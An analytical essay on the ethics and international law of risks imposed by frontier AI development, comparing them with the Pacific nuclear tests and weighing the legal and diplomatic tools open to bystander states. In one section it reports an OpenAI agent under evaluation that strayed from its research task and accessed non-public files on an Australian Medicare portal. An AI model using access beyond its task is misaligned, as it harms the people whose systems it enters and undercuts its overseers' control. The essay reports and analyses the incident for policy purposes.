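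Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, locate the wrong of imposing risk in the relationship between those who impose it and those exposed to it. In the political tradition they draw on, you dominate people if you have power over them that they cannot check, even if you use it kindly. One of their cases concerns residents of Chandler, Arizona, who slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being trialled on their streets. Those residents could at least vote for the state officials who allowed the trials. The Bikinians had no such check on the US Navy, and the Polynesians, whose case *Radiological risk imposition as environmental violence* examines, had none on the government that exposed them. Domination explains better than harm why the tests wronged people who stayed healthy, and the same objection can be made to AI development without showing that anyone is distressed.

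However, a right against all risk would forbid too much. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, so if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One is to treat a risk as violating rights only above a certain threshold, and the other is to let people impose risks if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, the main one being that there is no good account of where the threshold should be.

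The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a different limit. He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic can pass this test because most people who face its dangers also use the roads. The nuclear tests failed it because the islanders bore the danger while the testing powers got the weapons.

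AI developers have a better excuse than the testing powers had for not asking everyone they put at risk. Britain could have asked a few hundred people on Kiritimati, just as it asked the Australian government, which refused, but nobody can ask eight billion people one by one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) takes up what he finds in Hansson's work as the problem of paralysis, which is that no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but anything less would not be informed consent as doctors understand it. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue, and says no such elections have taken place. Even if the United States held one, people in Kiribati would not have a vote in it.

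### Who decides, and who benefits

There is good evidence that national advantage is one motive for developing frontier AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that "we're going to keep it that way", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.

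At the same meeting, the heads of two leading American AI companies said the danger reached everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend".

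Governments outside the leading AI countries have started to object. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, complained of standards that developing countries "did not adequately participate in shaping". The Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI; four years earlier there were five. He said many had asked who bears the risks and who is accountable when harm occurs. These governments' complaint is broader than that of the Pacific peoples because it also covers jobs, inequality and dependence on foreign technology.

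These countries also expect to gain from AI, which is an important difference from the nuclear tests. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right circumstances. Under Hansson's test, such benefits could justify some risk to people there, but only if the benefits reached them fairly and depended on taking the risk. For example, a clinic in Kinshasa may gain a great deal from existing models but much less from a race to build a more dangerous one.

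Some countries without leading AI companies also have more influence than the islanders did. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore could matter because they may host data centres for training powerful models, or the workers whose feedback developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. It adds that developing countries have shaped international rules on climate and patents. These arguments weaken the claim that everyone outside the countries building advanced AI is powerless, but they apply much less to a small island state with no data centres, whose influence would have to come mainly through alliances.

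### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, an unreleased model that can carry out tasks on the internet by itself, to research medical spending. The website held statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

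The Australian government took longer to learn about the breach than you would expect for one so serious. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public |
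| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it |

OpenAI therefore told Australia about twelve weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after recording it. The Australian government was responsible for the remaining delay before the prime minister's office heard. Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request show this. They also show that an official at the agency planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent, so the exposed country's government also wanted some control over what the public learned.

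A parliamentary committee that was already examining AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. The hearing produced several admissions and commitments, according to The Straits Times and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*:

- Kwon said the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.
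- He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.
- OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, and to check its agents' activity back to November 2025.
- It said it would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, which the government was considering.

The incident is good evidence that a company's tests in one country can accidentally reach another, but very weak evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. After the breach, Australia, like Pacific claimants, depended on the party that had run the test for information about what had happened.

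### Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe

Australia could base its case against France on measurements of fallout on its own soil, but nobody can measure an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages but accepts that no reliable estimates exist. Trump has called AI risks a "hoax". Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree, suggests that many find it implausible that an AI would turn against people, and then also dismiss the danger that AI will make other destructive technologies easier to create.

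This difference weakens the claim considerably. A state can hardly demand a remedy for a risk if it cannot show that the risk is more than negligible. What counts as negligible depends partly on how many people could die. Häggström supposes that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

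He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and philosophers have long disputed whether such calculations are sound.

Some people tolerate much higher risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all would be

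0.98^35 = 0.49, or 49 per cent.

Successive AI models have a lot in common, so their risks are probably not independent, and the total risk would grow more slowly than if they were. But a risk threshold still has to cover the whole programme of development, just as one for the Marshall Islands had to cover the whole testing programme, because people there received fallout from many tests.

Nuclear dangers were also uncertain before the tests, as the mistake over Bravo's yield shows. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, physicists had considered whether it might set the atmosphere alight. They thought this very unlikely, but their 1946 report still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model probably could not yet copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and that further research was needed. OpenAI released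 the model anyway. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. New Zealand sought a similar rule from the ICJ in 1995, without success.

A claim against AI development might not need a precise probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes how probable a harm is from how far events would have to depart from their normal course to produce it. Something can be improbable and still need no special explanation when it happens. An agent straying outside its task during a test is becoming an event of this kind, but the end of civilisation would need special explanation. Smith's approach would therefore support complaints about incidents like the Australian one more readily than complaints about extinction.

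In one respect, AI's critics have better evidence than the islanders did. The testing powers assured people they were safe, while Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that their own industry could endanger everyone. A company that says this cannot easily dismiss the same concern when a foreign government raises it. The statements are still weak evidence of the size of the risk, because both men were warning about what could happen without proper safeguards, and a company may gain from making its products sound powerful.

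### Companies build the models

Governments carried out the nuclear tests, so responsibility was clear. Private companies train most frontier models, largely for profit. This weakens the claim against the United States as a state, because another state can complain only about what the US government allowed or encouraged. A foreign government could cite Trump's statement about AI at the UN, "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Britain's share of responsibility for the American tests it allowed on Kiritimati is a partial precedent for such a claim.

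Because companies are involved, exposed people also have someone else to hold responsible. If imposing a risk is wrong because it is a form of domination, a company's power is at least as objectionable as a government's, since its directors do not face voters. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

A company may also be quicker to make amends. OpenAI apologised to Australians within two weeks of Albanese's announcement, while the Marshallese are still waiting for an American apology after more than seventy years. But the harm in Australia was far smaller, and OpenAI had a reputation and customers to protect there. It might not have sent a senior executive to a country with a small market and no regulator.

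### The developers' own citizens are exposed too

France and Britain kept the danger from their Pacific tests far from most of their own voters. But an AI system that escaped human control would threaten Americans and Chinese as much as anyone else. This weakens the complaint that the countries developing AI are treating outsiders as expendable. It also gives their governments a reason for caution that France did not have at Moruroa.

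A government does not gain the right to endanger foreigners by also endangering its own people. The atmospheric tests endangered both, because they spread fallout around the world. The campaign group ICAN says that everyone alive carries radioactive material from the tests, and cites physicians who project at least four million early deaths over time. The projection is uncertain because it adds up very small risks across billions of people, but many of those people live in the testing states. Their exposure did not make the tests any more acceptable to the Marshallese. Citizens also have a vote, which helped American downwinders obtain compensation. Americans today can vote for candidates who promise to restrain AI companies, but people in Tarawa or Nairobi cannot.

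Equal exposure is also likely only in the most extreme disasters. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, draws on research that divides risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Her main example is climate change, which poor countries have done least to cause and which often hits them hardest. Lesser AI disasters could follow the same pattern. For example, a cyberattack that an American hospital could survive might close the only hospital on an island. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists economic decline, more destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule among the dangers for the Global South.

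### A disaster might leave nobody to compensate

The Pacific peoples could demand compensation because most of them survived, as did the governments responsible. Human extinction would leave no claimants, no courts and no government or company to pay. This strengthens the objection to imposing the risk, because a state or company could no longer rely on one of the usual justifications, a promise to compensate the people it endangers.

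Compensation would still be possible after an AI disaster that most people survived, but the losses could exceed anything a company could pay. The Marshall Islands fund ran out even though the United States could afford to refill it, whereas a company that had caused worldwide damage might go bankrupt. Insurance or money that developers set aside beforehand would help with moderate losses, but no fund could cover the largest ones.

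The Marshallese petition of 1954 is a better model for claims about AI than the later lawsuits over land and illness. It asked for safeguards in case the tests continued, and most of these have counterparts for a country exposed to AI risk: safety tests before a model is released, prompt warning of incidents, its own experts to judge developers' reports, and funds available before anything goes wrong.

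## Which of these tools could a bystander state use against AI risk?

A bystander state probably has two good options. It can attach conditions to something AI developers want, such as access to its market, and it can help seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ, which doesn't require any particular state's consent. It cannot sue the United States or China there, because neither accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. International law may well require both countries to regulate their AI companies, but no judge has ruled on this. Small states have little to bargain with on their own, so most of these tools depend on allies.

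### The duty to regulate private companies

Under the no-harm rule, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule goes back to a ruling of 1941 on fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the fullest recent account of it. The opinion concerns climate change and binds nobody, but a government could follow its steps in an argument about AI:

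1. There must be a risk of significant harm. Judges weigh the probability of the harm together with its severity.
2. The state must act before the harm happens. It fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is uncertain.
3. It must have rules that cover private as well as public operators, and it must enforce them.
4. It must assess the risk in advance, and sometimes notify and consult the states that could suffer.

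The third step deals with the objection that companies, not governments, train the models. The Court held that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so a foreign government would not have to show that a company had acted on that state's behalf. It would also not have to prove damage to establish a breach, and would need to prove causation only if it wanted compensation.

American regulation looks weak by this standard. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 asks, but does not require, companies to submit new models for review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The United States could reply that due diligence lets each government choose its methods. It could also say that the evidence of AI risk is much weaker than the evidence on climate change, where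 the Court relied on reports that governments had already accepted. The new UN scientific panel on AI may eventually produce similar reports.

The rule may also not cover AI at all, since the opinion deals with the environment. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that spread abroad, the case would resemble the smelter's fumes, but the hacking of a government website would not. Costa Rica holds that the duty extends to non-physical harm through computer networks, and *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) discusses duties of due diligence in the use of AI. But in UN talks on cyberspace, governments have treated due diligence as a voluntary norm. A 1949 ICJ judgment may help, because its principle is not limited to the environment. After mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors, the Court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other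 states. A bystander state relying on this principle would have to show that the other state knew how its territory was being used.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue from human rights instead. They say the right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They accept that international law places no such duty on companies themselves. One attraction of this argument is that human rights bodies can already hear complaints. The United States, for example, has agreed that the UN Human Rights Committee may consider complaints from other states that accept the same procedure. However, the Committee cannot issue binding judgments, and the United States denies that its duties under the treaty the Committee oversees extend to people abroad.

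### Which countries could a bystander sue?

Few of the countries where large AI developers are based have accepted the ICJ's optional clause.

| Country | A developer there | Accepts the clause? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | No | It must consent to each case |
| China | DeepSeek | No | It must consent to each case |
| France | Mistral | No | It must consent to each case |
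| Britain | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Yes | It excludes many states and can change its terms at once |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | It can change its terms at once |

Many countries with less advanced AI industries accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Council of Europe (2017) counted 27 of its 47 members that had done so, including Germany and the Netherlands. The Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the ICJ* (2019) includes India and Japan. A bystander state can therefore more easily sue a country that supplies or uses frontier AI than either of the two countries that lead in building it.

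### A suit against Britain, step by step

Suppose that Talava, an invented Pacific republic, fears a model that a company in London is developing. *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), published by the International Court of Justice, sets out Britain's terms for accepting the court's jurisdiction. They exclude disputes with any country that is or has been a member of the Commonwealth, which rules out Kiribati, Fiji, Vanuatu and most other Pacific island states. Talava has never been a member, so this exclusion would not apply to it. The fastest timetable for its case would be as follows.

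| Date | Talava's step | Why it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Accepts the optional clause for disputes in general | Britain excludes states that accept it for one dispute only, or less than twelve months before suing |
| 1 September 2027 | Sends Britain a diplomatic note | Britain requires six months' written notice of the claim and of the intention to sue |
| 2 March 2028 | Files its case and asks for provisional measures | Both waiting periods have ended |

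The note should name the company, explain how British rules fall short of the no-harm rule, and ask for talks. Such a note would also satisfy the awareness test that the Marshall Islands failed. Talava could ask for the company's risk assessment and for prompt warning of incidents, and Britain might agree to both without a lawsuit.

The company could easily release its model during the year that Talava has to wait, so Talava would do better to challenge British regulation of all such models than to try to stop one. Talava's worst problem is that Britain can still change its terms immediately, and the notice rule would give Britain six months to exclude AI disputes.

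If Britain did not change its terms, Talava could ask for provisional measures. The ICJ has become stricter about these since the French cases, and now requires the applicant to show that its rights are plausible and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before judgment. Talava could rely on the company's safety reports, independent tests and earlier incidents. The judges would probably be more willing to order Britain to obtain and share safety information than to halt the company's work, because sharing information would do little damage if Talava's fears proved wrong. The court took about ten weeks to decide The Gambia's request for provisional measures against Myanmar.

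At the main stage, Talava would have to show plausible signs of danger and that Britain had failed to take measures within its power. Britain would point to its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with the companies. Talava could answer that a company is free to refuse. If the developer had an American parent, Britain might object that the Court could not judge the case without the United States. But in the climate opinion, the Court read the United Nations text as allowing a claim against one responsible state without the others, so a case limited to Britain's own rules would probably survive.

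Compensation would be much harder to obtain. Suppose the model helped someone disable Talava's only hospital. Talava would have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Britain's failure to regulate and the damage. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, warns that the inner workings of machine-learning systems complicate questions of causation. Talava would have one advantage over a cancer patient in Polynesia, because a computer attack can leave logs that identify its source, but the company would hold many of those logs.

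Even a successful suit might take years, and the most likely remedy would be a declaration that Britain must regulate better. In the Marshall Islands' case, the Court took almost two and a half years to rule that there was no dispute.

### An advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ any legal question, and no country can veto the request. A simple majority of those voting for or against has been enough. The Assembly's 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, even though 78 was less than two-thirds of the votes cast.

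Vanuatu's climate campaign shows how a small state can get the UN General Assembly to put a question to the International Court of Justice. Law students at the University of the South Pacific proposed the idea in 2019, and Vanuatu's government adopted it two years later. It recruited sponsors from several regions and asked about the obligations of all states, without naming any offender. On 29 March 2023 the Assembly approved the request without a vote, the first time it had sent the Court a question by consensus, according to Eye on ESG's *ICJ issues opinion on state obligations in respect of climate change* (2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) reports record participation by states and international organisations. Palau had announced a similar plan in 2011 but never won a vote on it.

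A request about AI would probably divide the Assembly, because the United States opposes new global rules. Supporters could still win the vote, because many governments have complained about their lack of influence. If supporters asked whether developing frontier AI is lawful, the answer might disappoint them. In 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and nuclear powers have relied on that uncertainty ever since. It would be safer to ask what states must do to regulate their developers and warn other countries of danger, because the climate opinion already contains most of an answer.

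An opinion can influence governments without binding them. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain should give up the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, and in May 2025 Britain agreed to transfer sovereignty to Mauritius. The United States then opposed the agreement. Prospect's *What the Chagos deal reversal tells us about the UK’s diplomatic weakness* (2026) argues that Britain had to accept President Trump's change of mind.

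### Which promises would bind a state?

France's statements became binding in 1974 because officials with the authority to commit it made them publicly and, in the Court's view, intended them to bind France. Applying the same conditions to three kinds of AI promise gives different results.

| Promise | Authority to commit a state | Public | Intention to bind the state | Could it bind the state? |
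|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pledge by a president: "We will warn every affected government within 72 hours of a serious AI incident" | Yes | Yes | Probably, especially if other governments had asked for it | Yes |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | The president has it; the executives do not | Yes | No | No |
| A company's safety policy | No | Usually | No | No |

Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that President Trump and six technology executives signed the accord. Each company is to adopt internal safety controls and appoint a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that the controls should stop AI systems from unintentionally hacking into other systems, which is what happened to the Australian health portal.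 Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it contains no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". French officials in 1974 also never mentioned a legal commitment, but they did say what France would do. In the accord, only the companies make promises, and the US government makes none.

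A company can rewrite its own safety policy, although any customers it misled may have a claim under national law. Australia could make OpenAI's promise of immediate incident reports enforceable by putting it into a government contract or a statute. The US government could also take on an obligation to enforce a company's policy by assuring other governments that it would do so.

Even if a president's pledge were binding, other states would still have no court in which to enforce it. The ICJ could rule on the French statements only because Australia and New Zealand already had cases before it.

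### Bargaining with minerals, sites and markets

An asset gives a state influence if developers cannot easily find it elsewhere and the state has not already signed it away. The Marshall Islands gave up much of the influence it could have drawn from the missile range at Kwajalein when it granted access to the range until 2066.

Mineral embargoes are a poorly targeted tool against AI developers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price. AI developers use only a small part of that cobalt, so an embargo aimed at them would mostly hurt battery makers and Congo's own treasury. The Netherlands could target AI developers more precisely through ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, and the US government has used this dependence to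 influence where ASML sells its machines.

A country that offers land and electricity for data centres has to compete with other countries before construction. It has more leverage afterwards, because the owner cannot move the building and the host can inspect it or cut its power. Even so, a host should write its safety conditions into the original permit, since changing the terms later would discourage other investors.

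Access to a large market is the strongest of these assets. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply the EU with the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they are based. A developer could withdraw from a market as small as Tonga's and lose almost no revenue, but withdrawing from the EU would be expensive.

Small Pacific states have created this kind of influence together in tuna fishing. Eight of them, including Kiribati and the Marshall Islands, set a common minimum price for each day a foreign vessel fishes in their waters. Their combined income rose from about 60 million dollars in 2010 to roughly 500 million within a decade. They succeeded because much of the world's tuna lives in their waters. They have no comparable hold over AI, so they would gain more by joining a larger group of buyers.

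### An agreement without the developers

Countries other than the United States and China could make a treaty among themselves, as Pacific governments did with the Treaty of Rarotonga and non-nuclear states did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The new treaty would not bind the two leading AI developers, but its members could set common conditions for buying AI, share incident reports and pay jointly for experts. They could also add protocols for the United States and China to sign later, like those in the Treaty of Rarotonga for the nuclear powers.

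Several proposals rely on middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economies that are not superpowers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries to act together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition of these countries agree not to build superintelligence, check one another's compliance and put trade pressure on countries that stay outside. The pressure would grow as more countries joined.

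This plan would give middle powers more influence than any of them has alone, but the first members would bear the heaviest burden. Many middle powers also depend on the United States for defence and on American companies for computing. Shared rules on incident reports would be an easier start, but even those would go against the recent trend. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit, in 2023, focused heavily on safety.

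In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks between the two leading countries might reduce the risk for everyone, but no other country is included, and neither government has to share what it learns.

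### Terms to settle before any harm

The Pacific peoples had to ask for warnings, records and money from governments that had already harmed them. A bystander state could try to negotiate terms for all three before AI harms its people.

**Notice.** Australia's twelve-week wait to hear of OpenAI's breach shows the need for a deadline. An agreement could require notice within hours and name a contact office on each side. The convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chornobyl disaster, is a good precedent. It requires a state to warn others at once if an accident could send radioactive material across their borders.

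AI developers could deposit test results and activity logs with an independent body, which would release these records to an affected government after an incident. Outsiders currently cannot even read all the American rules on AI. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a Washington policy group's complaint that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

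**Monitoring.** Nobody can observe from abroad what a model does inside a company's computers, so monitors need the developer's cooperation. The White House accord provides for outside auditors but leaves open who will choose them and what standards they will apply. A group of bystander states could ask to nominate some of the auditors, or at least to see their reports.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that researchers have studied compensation for AI harm, especially across borders, far less than prevention. A United Nations note describes principles from 2006 on sharing losses from hazardous activities. These principles apply even if the operator took proper care, but they are not binding.

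Two recent proposals deal with a company that cannot pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026) would let victims recover the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the system, without proving carelessness, and the developers would then divide the cost. An American law of this kind would help an islander only if it covered harm abroad and let foreigners sue. The other proposal, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make all frontier companies jointly liable for whatever part of a catastrophe the responsible company could not afford.

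If an AI system caused $100 billion in damage and its developer could pay only $30 billion before going bankrupt, the other companies would owe the remaining $70 billion under the second proposal, so each would have a reason to object to a rival's recklessness. A careful company could fairly complain about paying for a careless one, though it would also gain from an industry with fewer accidents. Oil companies already accept a similar arrangement. When a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner's liability, an international fund financed by companies that receive oil pays further compensation, up to a limit.

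Unlike the Marshall Islands fund, an AI fund would need a rule for adding money after a disaster, as well as an initial deposit.

### How these tools could backfire

Lawsuits can lead states to withdraw or narrow their acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. France and the United States withdrew theirs after being sued. Britain narrowed its terms in 2017, and its announcement to Parliament referred to the Marshall Islands case (Duncan 2017, *International Court of Justice*). Canada tightened its terms in 2023 after Iran sued it, and Germany did so in October 2025 in response to a suit by Nicaragua, according to Marquardt (2026), *Necessitated Negotiations*. A suit over AI might therefore lead a state to restrict its acceptance in ways that also block other claimants and suits on other subjects. The United States and China have no acceptance left to withdraw, so this is a reason for caution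 about suing Britain or Canada. Seeking an advisory opinion does not carry this risk.

Retaliation is a more immediate danger for a small country. In October 2025 governments were about to adopt a worldwide charge on emissions from ships. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A country that depends on American aid, like the Marshall Islands, could lose far more from retaliation than it would gain from its AI policy. Acting in a large group offers some protection, but the shipping vote shows it may not be enough. Requests for notice and records give Washington less reason to retaliate than demands for a halt.

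Critics also argue that pressure would fall mainly on open and careful countries, and so help whichever developer cared least about safety. This is a serious objection to any plan that slows only American or European companies. It is much weaker against rules on notice, records and insurance, which need not delay a model for long. A state can also apply the same conditions of sale to American and Chinese products.

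Finally, a developer could treat a payment or a notification agreement as proof that other countries had accepted the risk. The United States has used the Section 177 Agreement in much the same way since 1986. A bystander state can guard against this by insisting on a clause that preserves all its other claims, as the nuclear ban treaty does for the countries where weapons were tested.
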